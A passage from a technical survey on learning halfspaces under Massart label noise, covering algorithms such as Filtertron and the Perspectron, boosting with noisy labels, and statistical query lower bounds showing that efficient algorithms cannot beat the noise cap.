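They described learning as a game. The student chooses w, and an opponent chooses how much weight to give each input to maximize the LeakyReLU loss of w. The target w* has a negative loss under every weighting, again because the cap holds on every input. If the opponent can find a weighting under which w has a loss of zero or more, w has a higher loss than w* under that weighting. Since the loss is convex, its gradient then gives the student a direction that leads closer to w*.

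An opponent that can choose any weights is too powerful to simulate, because it could put all the weight on inputs so rare that the student never sees one. Chen and colleagues therefore allowed the opponent to choose only slabs, the sets of inputs within some distance r of the current hyperplane, and required each slab to contain at least a share ε of the inputs. They proved that this restricted opponent is still strong enough, since whenever w has a label error of λ + 2ε or more, w has a loss of zero or more on some slab containing at least a share 2ε of the inputs.

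In the earlier example, where w ≈ (0.89, 0.46), the slab within 0.05 of the hyperplane contains only the misclassified point. The loss on this slab is positive, and a gradient step turns w towards that point. This algorithm searches near the hyperplane for mistakes it can correct, unlike the 2019 algorithm, which searches far from the hyperplane for inputs it can safely label.

The algorithm, Filtertron, repeats this step until w passes a test on fresh examples. Every step has a component of at least γε/8 in the direction of w*, so the process must end. The impossibility result for convex losses does not apply because it concerns a loss fixed in advance, whereas Filtertron's loss changes with w. A version that replaces gradient descent with a cutting-plane method, which repeatedly rules out regions that cannot contain w*, needs about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples, compared with about 1/(γ³ε⁵) for the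 2019 algorithm.

For halfspaces without a margin, Chen and colleagues divided each input by its distance from the current hyperplane, which magnifies the inputs close to the hyperplane. The resulting update is almost the same as the one Cohen used for random classification noise in 1997. Cohen's version had an extra scaling factor between agreements and disagreements, which apparently prevented an analysis under Massart noise, and removing it was enough to make the method work.

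The student can also use the game to simplify a complicated classifier that it can query but not inspect. The opponent can concentrate on inputs where w and the classifier disagree, since w must do badly there if the classifier is much better overall. With about d/(γ²ε⁴) examples, the student obtains a halfspace whose label error is within ε of the classifier's. This holds even if the classifier's error is close to OPT, which Filtertron alone is not guaranteed to achieve.

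Chen and colleagues also tested Filtertron on synthetic and census data. On a synthetic mixture of two Gaussian clusters with different error rates, logistic regression found a direction almost perpendicular to the true one. They then added label noise to the UCI Adult dataset of census records, at rates that varied by demographic group. Adding more noise outside a group could make standard algorithms' predictions for that group much worse. Filtertron avoided this effect and had competitive overall accuracy.

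### Inputs without a margin

Real data often have no margin, or one so small that a bound containing 1/γ is useless. For such data, the 2019 algorithm assumes that each input consists of integers that take b bits to write down. Before each round, it removes outliers, which are inputs unusually far out in some direction, and rescales the rest. A reasonable share of the remaining inputs then lies at a useful distance from any hyperplane through the origin, which can replace the margin in the argument. The algorithm needs about d³b³/ε⁵ examples.

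Oddly, the dependence on b means that recording the same inputs to more decimal places increases the number of labels needed, which is not true of ERM. This dependence comes from the outlier step, and John Dunagan and Santosh Vempala had already proved that no method of removing points and applying a linear map can avoid it.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Tzamos (2021), in *Forster Decomposition and Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, removed the dependence on b by adding a transformation of the inputs. Multiplying an input by a positive number does not change the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so the student may rescale every input by a different factor without affecting the target or the noise. The student seeks a linear map A such that, after replacing each x with Ax/‖Ax‖, all inputs have length 1 and their average squared component is 1/d in every direction. The squared distance from any hyperplane through the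 origin then averages 1/d and never exceeds 1, so at least a fraction 1/(2d) of the inputs have a squared distance of 1/(2d) or more, whatever the value of b.

Such maps, which Jürgen Forster had studied in 2002, do not always exist. For example, if half of the inputs lie in a subspace of d/3 dimensions, they will still lie in a subspace of at most d/3 dimensions after any linear map and any rescaling, and their average squared component in that subspace will be too large. Later work had shown that a suitable map exists unless some subspace of k dimensions contains more than a fraction k/d of the inputs.

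The 2021 algorithm looks for such an overcrowded subspace. If it finds one, it keeps only the inputs in it, searches again within it if necessary, and then computes the map. The 2019 method then produces a partial classifier, which labels some of these inputs and leaves the rest unlabeled. The algorithm repeats these steps on all the inputs still unlabeled, until few remain. The error is still η + ε, but the number of examples needed is now polynomial in d and 1/ε alone.

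The running time still depends on b. Diakonikolas and colleagues thought this was probably unavoidable, because learning halfspaces from correct labels amounts to linear programming, and all known polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming have the same dependence. *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Approximate Forster Transforms* (2022) later gave a method for approximating the map in which the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on b.

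### Margin algorithms that need fewer examples

For halfspaces with a margin γ, the best efficient algorithm still needed 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples, far more than the 1/(γ²ε) that suffice with unlimited computation when η is well below one half. Two groups independently found algorithms that need only about 1/(γ²ε²) examples and presented them at NeurIPS 2024, though the current versions of both papers are from 2025. One algorithm is the Perspectron, from *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025), and the other is by Diakonikolas and Zarifis. Both return a single halfspace with a label error of at most η + ε.

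Diakonikolas and Zarifis explain that the earlier methods needed so many examples because they estimate the loss within a region that may contain only a share ε of the inputs. An accurate estimate takes at least 1/ε² examples from the region, and the student must draw about 1/ε examples to get each one, which gives 1/ε³. The factor 1/γ⁴ comes from having to estimate the loss to within γε in each of about 1/γ² rounds.

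The new algorithms use every example and give more weight to those near the current hyperplane. Dividing the LeakyReLU loss by |⟨w, x⟩| cancels the distance factor, so that with λ = η the average loss is exactly the label error minus η. This weighted loss is not convex in w, but it is convex for any fixed weights, so the algorithms compute the weights from the current w and hold them fixed during each gradient step. If the current w has a label error of η + ε or more, its weighted loss is at least ε, while the target w*'s is zero or less. The gradient step therefore moves w towards w* on average. *Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2024) had used similar weights for an online version of the problem.

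Only w* is guaranteed a margin, not the current w, so some inputs may lie extremely close to the current hyperplane, and a single one could have an enormous weight. To prevent this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the weight 1/(|⟨w, x⟩| + γ), while Diakonikolas and Zarifis use 1/max(|⟨w, x⟩|, γ/2). Both weights are at most of order 1/γ, and both papers use the target's margin to show that the updates still make progress towards w* in expectation.

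The Perspectron starts from w = 0 and makes one update for each example (x, y), with a step size s:

w ← w + s·(y − β·sign(⟨w, x⟩))·x / (|⟨w, x⟩| + γ).

Here every example moves w towards agreeing with its label, with weight 2(1 − η) if w disagrees with the label and 2η if it already agrees, whereas Rosenblatt's Perceptron changes w only when they disagree. For η = 0.1, a disagreement has nine times the weight of an agreement.

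With these strengths, the average pull towards the correct side is 2(η − η(x)) at an input where w is correct and 2(1 − η − η(x)) where w is wrong. Neither quantity can be negative under Massart noise, so no input pulls w the wrong way on average. If an input had a flip probability above η and w classified it correctly, it would pull w away from the correct side on average.

The proof that the Perspectron works is about two pages long and tracks the expected squared distance between w and w*. As long as every w so far has had a label error of at least η + ε/2, this distance falls by at least 2sε − 4s²/γ² per step. It starts at 1 and cannot go below zero. With a suitable s, 16/(γ²ε²) steps therefore give at least a 50% chance that one of the vectors has an error below η + ε/2. The student repeats the run a few times and picks the best vector using a fresh sample of about 1/ε² examples.

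The table compares sample sizes for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Label error | Output | Examples | For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | η + ε | Decision list | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | η + ε | Halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues; Diakonikolas and Zarifis | η + ε | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
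| ERM, unlimited computation | OPT + ε | Halfspace | 1/(βγ²ε) | 2,000/β |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues subtitled their paper "Massart is No Harder than Random" because the best efficient algorithms for random classification noise, published in 2023, also need about 1/(γ²ε²) examples. Much of the remaining gap to ERM may be unavoidable for efficient algorithms. Even under random noise, lower bounds apply to statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. Diakonikolas and Zarifis give the strongest of these bounds as about 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε), or 6,000 examples in the table's setting.

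The comparison with random noise is about the number of examples needed to reach η + ε. A student who reaches η + ε under random noise has done almost as well as possible, because OPT equals η, but under Massart noise OPT may be far below η. The two new algorithms guarantee that the student does no worse than if the supervisor had erred at rate η on every input. They do not guarantee any benefit from inputs where the supervisor is more reliable.

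Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain a better error guarantee when the learner is given information about how label reliability depends on distance from the true hyperplane. They replace the constant noise cap η with a known function that falls as |⟨w*, x⟩| grows. The label error is then at most ε above the average cap. If the cap is 49% for the tenth of inputs nearest the hyperplane and 5% for the rest, the benchmark is 9.4% instead of 49%. Their algorithm needs a larger sample, of about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples. An earlier algorithm by Chen and colleagues works even if the function is unknown, but it needs many more examples.

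Neither of the two NeurIPS papers settles how many examples an efficient algorithm needs without a margin. Diakonikolas and Zarifis expect that their approach would give a bound of poly(d)/ε², with a higher power of d than necessary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give d/ε² as the goal.

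## Boosting weak learners under Massart noise

The algorithms of the previous section rely on the geometry of hyperplanes, but boosting works for any class of rules that has a weak learner, meaning an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that, when labels are correct, repeated calls to a weak learner are enough to build a hypothesis with arbitrarily low error.

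### A weak learner and a weak supervisor

A weak learner with advantage τ takes examples from any distribution of inputs and returns a hypothesis with error at most 1/2 − τ on that distribution. (Most papers write γ for the advantage, but γ also usually denotes the margin.) A weak supervisor is a source of labels that are right slightly more than half the time. Boosting improves on a weak learner's accuracy by using the labels to find where its hypotheses fail. If the labels are poor, a disagreement between a hypothesis and a label could mean that either one is wrong.

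The weak learner's guarantee is also stronger than it sounds, because it covers every distribution, including one concentrated on the inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong. No fixed labelling can beat chance on every distribution unless it is perfect, since a distribution could consist of a single input the labelling gets wrong. Supervisor C from the first section, for example, is right on 55% of inputs but always wrong on a distribution confined to the other 45%. A weak learner can meet the guarantee because it can return a different hypothesis for each distribution. A Massart supervisor is above chance on every distribution only because its errors are random.

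In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker language model supplies the labels for training a stronger one. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) and *EnsemW2S* (2025) both use AdaBoost to combine several weak models to supervise the stronger one. AdaBoost weights each model by its measured error, so the result depends on having a training set with trustworthy labels. The term "weak-to-strong generalization" can be confused with "weak-to-strong learning", which da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025) use as a name for boosting itself in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*.

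### Why ordinary reweighting fails

A booster has to work with any weak learner that meets the definition, even one that classifies the same small set of inputs correctly in every round and guesses on the rest. To get new information from such a learner, the booster lowers the weight of examples that earlier hypotheses classify correctly, until that small set can no longer provide the required advantage.

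AdaBoost gives a mislabelled example exponentially more weight as more hypotheses disagree with its label. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, report that other researchers had blamed this tendency for AdaBoost's poor results on noisy data. Smooth boosters, which limit the weight of any single example, were originally designed to tolerate noise, according to Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem*.

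Under Massart noise, limiting the weight of each example isn't enough, because the weak learner is guaranteed an advantage only if every input in the reweighted distribution still has a flip probability below one half. Suppose an input has a flip probability of 20% and the hypotheses so far predict its correct label. The booster reduces the weight of its correctly labelled copies to w and leaves the wrongly labelled ones at 1. The effective flip probability is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8w), which is 33% at w = 0.5, 50% at w = 0.25 and 71% at w = 0.1. The guarantee therefore no longer applies once w drops to 0.25, even though no example has gained weight.

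### A booster that withholds examples

In *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues gave the first efficient booster for this setting. It needs a weak learner that, under Massart noise with any cap below 1/2 − α, returns a hypothesis with label error at most 1/2 − τ. This α is unrelated to Tsybakov's exponent. The advantage τ cannot exceed α, because when every label is flipped with probability just below 1/2 − α, even the target has an advantage of only about α.

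The booster keeps a score G(x), initially zero, for every input x and predicts the sign of G(x). Each round has four steps.

1. The booster gives an example weight 1 if its label disagrees with the current prediction and weight e^(−|G(x)|) if it agrees. If |G(x)| has reached a threshold s, the booster withholds the input with both of its labels. Withholding only the label that agrees with the prediction could leave nothing but wrong labels for that input.
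2. The weak learner receives a sample drawn according to these weights and returns a hypothesis h. The booster adds (τ/8)·h(x) to the score of every input that it has not withheld.
3. The booster tests its predictions on the withheld inputs, using fresh examples. If these inputs are common enough to matter and the label error on them is clearly above η, the booster was overconfident. It then moves their scores towards zero by τ/8, which is enough to bring all of them back below the threshold.
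4. If the average weight of an example has fallen to about η, the booster stops and outputs its predictions. Otherwise it starts another round.

The threshold is s = ln((1 − η)/(η + c)), where c = 4ηα/(1 − 2α). An input with a score below s keeps a weight of at least (η + c)/(1 − η) on its correct label. Its effective flip probability is therefore at most η/(2η + c), which equals 1/2 − α, the highest noise rate the weak learner can tolerate. For η = 10% and α = 0.05, s is about 2. Below this threshold, correct labels keep at least about 14% of their original weight, and no effective flip probability exceeds 45%.

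Every misclassified example that the booster has not withheld has full weight, so a low average weight means that few such examples remain. The test in step 3 controls the error on the withheld inputs. When the booster brings inputs back, it makes progress on the examples it had misclassified, at weight 1, and loses ground on those it had classified correctly, at a weight of about (η + c)/(1 − η). It makes net progress only if the label error on the withheld inputs is above roughly η + c, which is why the error stops at the cap.

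Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a final label error of η + ε for any ε of at least 8ηα/(1 − 2α). At the smallest such ε, the error is η(1 + O(α)). If the noise cap η is 10%, this is 14.4% for α = 0.05 and 10.8% for α = 0.01. The hypothesis disagrees with the target with probability at most (η + ε)/(1 − η), because wherever it does, it also disagrees with the label with probability at least 1 − η.

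For supervisor B, whose cap is 49%, the weak learner works only if α is below 0.01, and the guaranteed label error is below 50% only if α is below about 0.0025. Even then, the guarantee never falls below 49%, which barely limits the target error, as the previous section showed.

The proof bounds the number of rounds with a potential function that starts at 1, cannot become negative and falls by at least ητ²/128 per round. There are therefore at most 128/(ητ²) rounds. The potential falls faster in the early rounds, when most examples still have a high weight, and accounting for this reduces the bound to order log²(1/η)/τ². With correct labels, a booster that must work for every class needs about log(1/ε)/τ² rounds. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (Prairie and Tan, 2026) removes the factor 1/τ² for classes with a particular closure property, but not for noisy labels.

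### Learning unions of rectangles

The 2019 halfspace algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is a specialised booster, and the general version extends its guarantee to other classes. The 2021 paper applies the general version to unions of k axis-parallel rectangles in d dimensions, where the target is +1 inside at least one rectangle and −1 elsewhere. Each rectangle is defined by at most 2d inequalities of the form "coordinate i is below t" or "coordinate i is above t".

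The weak learner relies on a counting argument. A negative input violates at least one inequality of each rectangle. Choosing one violated inequality per rectangle gives at most (2d)^k combinations, and each combination defines a simple rectangle that lies entirely in the negative region. Since these simple rectangles cover the negative region, one of them contains at least a 1/(2d)^k share of it. For two rectangles in ten dimensions, this minimum share is 1/400.

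If very few labels are negative, the weak learner predicts +1 everywhere. Otherwise, it considers the simple rectangles whose sides pass through sample points and that contain enough examples. It picks the one with the smallest share of positive labels and predicts −1 inside it. Outside, it predicts the more common label. This search works under Massart noise because a region in which every correct label is −1 must have a majority of −1 labels, however the supervisor distributes its errors. The search could fail if the supervisor were above chance only on average, because an entire rectangle could then be labeled wrongly.

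The advantage is of order α²/O(d)^k. With α = ε/8, the booster reaches a label error of η + ε using k·d^(O(k))·poly(1/ε, 1/η) examples. The running time is polynomial in d when the number of rectangles k is fixed, but it grows very quickly with k. No efficient Massart learner for this class existed before. Under adversarial label noise, even weakly learning a single rectangle is computationally hard.

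### Why black-box boosters cannot beat the cap

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that their booster's error is essentially the best possible. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time black-box booster can guarantee a label error of η(1 + o(α)), even when OPT is far below η. A black-box booster may choose the weak learner's samples and use the hypotheses it returns, but cannot inspect its code.

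The proof constructs a case in which the weak learner never has to provide any useful information. With a cap of 10% and α = 0.05, the target is +1 on 10.1% of inputs and −1 on the rest, in a pattern that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The supervisor flips 10% of the labels on a set of negative inputs that makes up less than 0.005% of all inputs, and makes no mistakes elsewhere, so OPT is below 0.0005%.

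The weak learner predicts the majority label for any input that appears often in its sample and −1 for every other input. The booster could have produced such a hypothesis itself. To get a more informative hypothesis, the booster has to supply a sample in which nearly half the labels are +1, so that always predicting −1 has no advantage.

One way to do this is to keep only about 11% of the examples labelled −1. On the few noisy inputs, this discards correct labels and keeps wrong ones, which raises the flip probability from 10% to 49.7%. The weak learner's guarantee covers only flip probabilities below 45%, so the learner can still answer −1. Another way is to relabel a random 44% of the −1 examples as +1, which raises the flip probability on the noisy inputs to 49.9%. The booster cannot leave out the noisy inputs because it cannot tell a wrong +1 from a correct one.

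The booster therefore gets no help from the weak learner, and it cannot predict the pattern by itself. It can do no better than predict −1 everywhere, which gives an error of 10.1% even though more than 99.999% of the labels are correct. A noticeably more accurate booster would give a way to distinguish the target from a random function, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

Kalai and Servedio had found the same limit for random classification noise. Their booster reaches a target error of η + ε, and no efficient black-box booster can get below η. The limit is easiest to see when positive inputs are rarer than noise. If 5% of inputs are positive and every label is wrong with probability 10%, only 32% of the examples labelled +1 are truly positive, so the booster cannot assemble a balanced sample. But under random noise OPT equals η, so their result left open whether a Massart booster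 could benefit when the noise rate is usually far below η. The 2021 bound shows that a black-box booster cannot benefit from this.

Both bounds limit boosting, and neither shows that the underlying classes are hard to learn. In both constructions, each class contains a single rule, which the booster does not know but an algorithm designed for that class could output. Kalai and Servedio also give two ways to avoid their bound. A booster with exponential time can try every guess about which labels are wrong. A booster can also use a slightly stronger weak learner, whose hypotheses must have covariance with the target bounded away from zero. A constant prediction has zero covariance with anything, so this learner cannot answer "always −1". Kalai and Servedio show that it can be boosted to any accuracy under random noise.

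### Boosting under adversarial label noise

Recent work has focused on agnostic boosting, where the labels may be arbitrary. A rule's correlation with the labels is 1 minus twice its label error. An agnostic weak learner must achieve a fixed fraction of the best correlation of any rule in the class, minus a small allowance. For example, if the best rule has a label error of 45%, its correlation is 0.10. With a fraction of one half and an allowance of 0.01, the weak learner must reach a correlation of 0.04, or a label error of 48%.

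This requirement applies to every distribution of labelled examples, so it still holds after reweighting and the booster does not need to withhold anything. Agnostic boosters can come within ε of the best label error in the class, whereas the Massart booster's error stops falling at the cap. Agnostic boosters achieve this better result under a harsher noise model because they rely on a much stronger assumption about the weak learner. For halfspaces, weak agnostic learning is believed to be intractable, so there may be no efficient weak learner to boost.

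da Cunha and colleagues showed in 2025 that any agnostic weak learner will do, provided the fraction exceeds the allowance, but their method tries every possible relabelling of the sample and takes exponential time. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, kept the nearly optimal sample size and made the running time polynomial in the number of examples n, with the weak learner's parameters held fixed. The exponent can be very large. If the weak learner needs m₀ examples per call, the bound on the number of calls is of order n^(m₀+3).

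These guarantees concern label error, so a successful agnostic booster, like ERM, can end up copying supervisor C's mistakes.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) instead bounds the error on correctly labelled data when the training labels contain arbitrary mistakes. Its booster minimises the worst-case error over a set of distributions that resemble the sample. Compared with the rule the method would learn from unlimited clean data, the noise increases the error by at most twice the share of wrong labels, multiplied by the total difference between the coefficients of that rule and the one actually learned. This term can be small when few labels are wrong. When 45% are wrong, the difference is multiplied by 0.9, so the bound is informative only if the noise has barely changed the coefficients.

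## Why statistical query algorithms cannot beat the noise cap

Black-box boosters cannot get below the noise cap, and between 2020 and 2022 three papers showed that statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot either, even when they are designed to use the geometry of halfspaces. SQ algorithms use data only through averages, and they include nearly every known learning method. The proofs do not depend on unproven assumptions such as the existence of one-way functions, but they do not cover algorithms that use data in other ways.

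### Learning from averages

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, replaced the student's examples with an oracle. The student submits a bounded function q(x, y) and a tolerance τ (earlier, τ was the advantage of a weak learner), and the oracle returns any number within τ of the average of q over labelled examples. For instance, the student can ask how often positive examples have x₃ = 0, but it never sees individual examples. An efficient SQ algorithm makes polynomially many queries, each with a tolerance of at least one over a polynomial.

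Averaging q over about 1/τ² examples simulates the oracle, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. Many standard methods need only such averages. Gradient descent uses the average gradient, and spectral methods use average products of coordinates. Other methods need small changes to fit the model. The conjunction learner from the first section deletes a condition as soon as one positive example violates it, which no average can reveal. Kearns's version deletes a condition only if a noticeable share of positive examples violate it. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, surveys the model's uses and says it captures many current techniques. Nasser and Tiegel point out that the algorithms that reach η + ε for Massart halfspaces also fit the model.

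### Why random noise does little harm and Massart noise does more

Kearns designed the model to find algorithms that tolerate noise. Any query can be split into two parts, q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y, where a(x) is the mean of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. If every label is flipped with probability η, the average of q over noisy examples is

average of a(x) + (1 − 2η) × average of b(x)·f(x).

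The student can estimate the first term from the inputs alone, subtract it, and divide the rest by 1 − 2η to recover the answer for clean labels. If η is unknown, the student can try a grid of values and keep the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels. The division magnifies sampling errors, so the student needs more examples by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 100 at η = 0.45. Every efficient SQ algorithm therefore has an efficient version that tolerates random classification noise.

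The correction also works if the error rate changes over time, as when a faulty instrument produces bursts of wrong labels. Kearns showed that the student can shuffle the sample and then treat the noise as random. But his proof requires the error rate to be the same for all inputs at any moment, and he warned that dropping this condition seems to limit efficient learning severely.

In one of his own examples, inputs are spread evenly in all directions, so the share of inputs on which two halfspaces through the origin disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°. The student can therefore measure the target's angle to each of d trial directions and work out its weights. If every label is wrong with probability 10%, a trial halfspace with a label error of 30% disagrees with the target on (0.3 − 0.1)/0.8 = 25% of inputs, so the angle is 45°. Under Massart noise with a cap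 of 10%, the same label error is consistent with any angle from 40° to 60°, depending on where the supervisor errs.

Chen and colleagues describe the problem using a tilted distribution D′, in which the probability of each input is multiplied by 1 − 2η(x) and then rescaled. Under Massart noise, the second term of a query becomes the average of (1 − 2η(x))·b(x)·f(x) over D. This equals Z times the average of b(x)·f(x) over D′, where Z is the average of 1 − 2η(x) over D. For supervisor B, whose weights are 0.18 and 0.02, Z is 0.10 and D′ places 90% of its probability on the easier half of the inputs. Averages that involve the label therefore describe clean labels on D′, while averages of the inputs alone describe D. A student who combines them mixes measurements from two distributions without knowing how they differ.

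A learner that queries only correlations with the label, of the form b(x)·y, avoids this conflict. After guessing Z, it gets the answers it would get from clean data drawn from D′. If it can learn from clean labels under every distribution, it finds a hypothesis with small error on D′. By the identity in the first section, the excess label error of this hypothesis is exactly Z times that error. Chen and colleagues used this argument to show that any class with an efficient distribution-free algorithm that uses only correlational queries can be learned to OPT + ε under Massart noise. But halfspaces have no such algorithm. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2011 that correlational queries cannot efficiently learn even conjunctions under every distribution.

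### The first lower bound

Chen and colleagues also ran the argument in reverse. The inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, and the target is a conjunction of k of the bits. The supervisor chooses its flip probabilities so that the tilted distribution D′ is one of Feldman's hard distributions. Because the student already knows that the inputs are uniform, it learns nothing from averages of the inputs alone and can learn only from correlations on D′. An SQ algorithm that reached OPT + ε here would give a correlational algorithm that Feldman ruled out.

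This construction uses a very low noise cap, 2^(−ck) for some constant c between 0 and 1, and the SQ algorithm must come within 2^(−k)/12 of OPT. This requires about (n/8k)^(k/9) queries, which is more than any polynomial if k grows with n, or comparably fine tolerances. OPT is about half the cap, so the bound does not rule out an efficient SQ algorithm that always gets within a constant factor of OPT, such as 3·OPT.

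The bound applies to students who have only labels to learn from. A student with query access to an accurate classifier could use the distillation method described earlier. Finding an accurate predictor is therefore harder than expressing it as a halfspace.

### How a rule can hide from averages

Ruling out constant-factor approximations required a different construction. Its logic is easiest to see in an example that Kearns used to show the limits of his model. A parity rule checks whether a secret subset of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the inputs are uniformly random, the correct answer to any yes-or-no query hardly depends on which parity rule is the target, and its variance over all 2ⁿ rules is at most 1/2^(n+2).

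With n = 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, the exact answer to a query differs from its average over all rules by more than the tolerance for at most about two rules in a trillion. The oracle can return that average every time, and each query then eliminates at most about two candidates in a trillion. The student therefore needs hundreds of billions of queries to find the subset.

*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) replaced the secret subset with a secret direction in space. The version below is a later simplification by Nasser and Tiegel.

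### Building the hard instance

1. **Hide a direction.** Inputs have m coordinates, and v is a secret vector of length 1. Each label is +1 with probability 1 − η and −1 with probability η. In every direction perpendicular to v, the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Along v, inputs labelled +1 follow a distribution P and inputs labelled −1 follow a distribution Q.
2. **Make P resemble a Gaussian.** Start with the Gaussian curve, keep only narrow, evenly spaced bands, and scale them up until the total probability is 1 again. The result looks nothing like a Gaussian, but its moments (the averages of ⟨v, x⟩, ⟨v, x⟩² and so on) are almost the same. If the bands are one standard deviation apart, the variance is wrong by at most about two parts in ten million. At half a standard deviation, the discrepancy is about 10⁻³².
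3. **Separate the labels near the centre.** Q is a copy of P, except that each band within a central region moves sideways by twice its width, into the gap between bands. If the bands are narrow enough, this barely changes the moments. Outside the central region, P and Q are identical.
4. **Choose the target.** The target is −1 on the shifted bands and +1 everywhere else. In the central region, all inputs in the bands of P are labelled +1 and all inputs in the bands of Q are labelled −1, so every label is correct. Outside it, labels are −1 with probability η although the target is +1, so the flip probability is exactly η.
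5. **Turn the target into a halfspace.** The target is −1 on several separate intervals of ⟨v, x⟩, so it is the sign of a polynomial with two roots per interval. Replace each input by the list of all its monomials, such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₃², up to the polynomial's degree. The polynomial is a weighted sum of these new coordinates, which makes the target a halfspace. With 20 variables and degree up to 4, the list has 10,626 entries.

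The result satisfies the Massart condition, and the flip probability is always 0 or η. If η = 40% and the central region extends four standard deviations each way, only about 0.006% of inputs lie outside it, so OPT is about 0.0025%. A student who always answers +1 has a label error of 40%.

The proof that an efficient SQ student cannot do better compares this situation with a second one, in which the inputs are fully Gaussian and the labels are independent of them. Labels are still −1 with probability η, so every hypothesis has a label error of at least η. A student who could get noticeably below η in the first situation could therefore tell the two apart with one more query, for the error of its own hypothesis. An efficient student cannot do this, because its queries hardly distinguish the two situations.

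The reason is similar to the one for parities. Let c = ⟨u, v⟩ for two candidate directions u and v. Diakonikolas and Kane measure how similarly the two candidates depart from the Gaussian case by a sum of the form

a₁²c + a₂²c² + a₃²c³ + …,

where the coefficients a₁, …, aⱼ depend only on the first j moments of P, and vanish if these moments are Gaussian. (Q has a similar sum.) If the first k moments match exactly, the sum starts at c^(k+1). For c = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 10⁻¹¹. A space of m dimensions contains exponentially many directions whose pairwise values of c are this small, so most candidates have almost nothing in common that a query could detect. Each query eliminates only a tiny share of them.

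The polynomial is needed because no halfspace in the original m dimensions would work. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that if two distributions match even a few Gaussian moments, any halfspace contains almost the same share of each. The target would then be +1 about as often on inputs labelled −1 as on inputs labelled +1, which is impossible under Massart noise.

The construction also depends on the few inputs outside the central region. The target polynomial is positive on all of P and negative on almost all of Q, but its average is nearly the same under both because their moments match. It must therefore take very large positive values on the rare inputs of Q in the outer region, enough to outweigh its negative values on the rest of Q. These inputs are too rare to affect OPT much, but they dominate the averages that would otherwise reveal v. Without the outer region, every label would be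 correct, and known SQ algorithms could learn the target.

Treating each monomial as a coordinate of the final halfspace weakens the bound. With bands half a standard deviation apart over four standard deviations each way, there are 17 shifted bands, so the polynomial has degree 34. For m = 20 variables, the halfspace then has about 320 trillion coordinates. A bound that is exponential in m is therefore much weaker in terms of d, the number of coordinates. Nasser and Tiegel choose m and the degree so that the number of queries still grows faster than any polynomial in d, although far more slowly than an exponential.

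### From a constant fraction of the cap to the cap itself

In the first version of their paper, from December 2020, Diakonikolas and Kane proved only that efficient SQ algorithms cannot reach an error of one over a power of log d. The version of November 2021 raised this to a constant times η. In their construction, the bands become wider with distance from the centre until they overlap, and the density of P in the outer region is only guaranteed to be at least some constant fraction c of the density of Q. To keep the flip probability below the cap there, they have to make the label −1 rarer. Its share falls from η to

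cη / (1 − η(1 − c)),

and this is also the error of the student who always answers +1, so the proof cannot show that any smaller improvement is hard. For η = 40% and c = 1/2, the bound is 25%.

Nasser and Tiegel made P and Q exactly equal in the outer region, which gives c = 1 and a bound of η. This requires very narrow bands with a density far above the Gaussian's, and the general SQ bound of Diakonikolas and Kane weakens as the density rises. Nasser and Tiegel compensated by using more dimensions and candidate directions closer to perpendicular.

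| Work | Label error that efficient SQ algorithms cannot reach | OPT in the hard instance |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | OPT + ε, for very small ε | About half the cap |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | Below a constant times η | 2^(−(log d)^c), for any c < 1 |
| Nasser and Tiegel | Below η, for every cap up to and including 1/2 | 2^(−(log d)^c), for some c < 1 |

For caps near one half, a separate construction by Diakonikolas and Kane had given a bound of 1/2 minus a constant times √(1/2 − η). If the constant is 1, that is about 40% at η = 49%, compared with 49% for Nasser and Tiegel. All three results apply to algorithms that may output any efficiently computable hypothesis, including the decision lists of the 2019 algorithm. Efficient SQ algorithms can reach η + ε, so the cap is the exact limit for them.

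### A cap of one half

The construction still works at η = 1/2. Half the labels are then +1 and half are −1, so a constant answer has an error of 50%, and no efficient SQ student can do noticeably better. The supervisor here labels every input in the central region correctly and labels the rest by coin toss, but the share labelled by coin toss shrinks towards zero as d grows.

Amit Daniely had proved a similar SQ bound in 2016 for adversarial label noise. For SQ algorithms, halfspaces with a Massart cap of one half are therefore just as hard as halfspaces in the agnostic model, even though under Massart noise no input's label is wrong with probability above one half. The result also shows how much the earlier algorithms depend on a cap strictly below one half. They guarantee an error of about 45% when the cap is 45%, however the noise is arranged, but guarantee nothing when the cap is 50%,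 even if almost every label is correct.

### The same limit under Tsybakov noise

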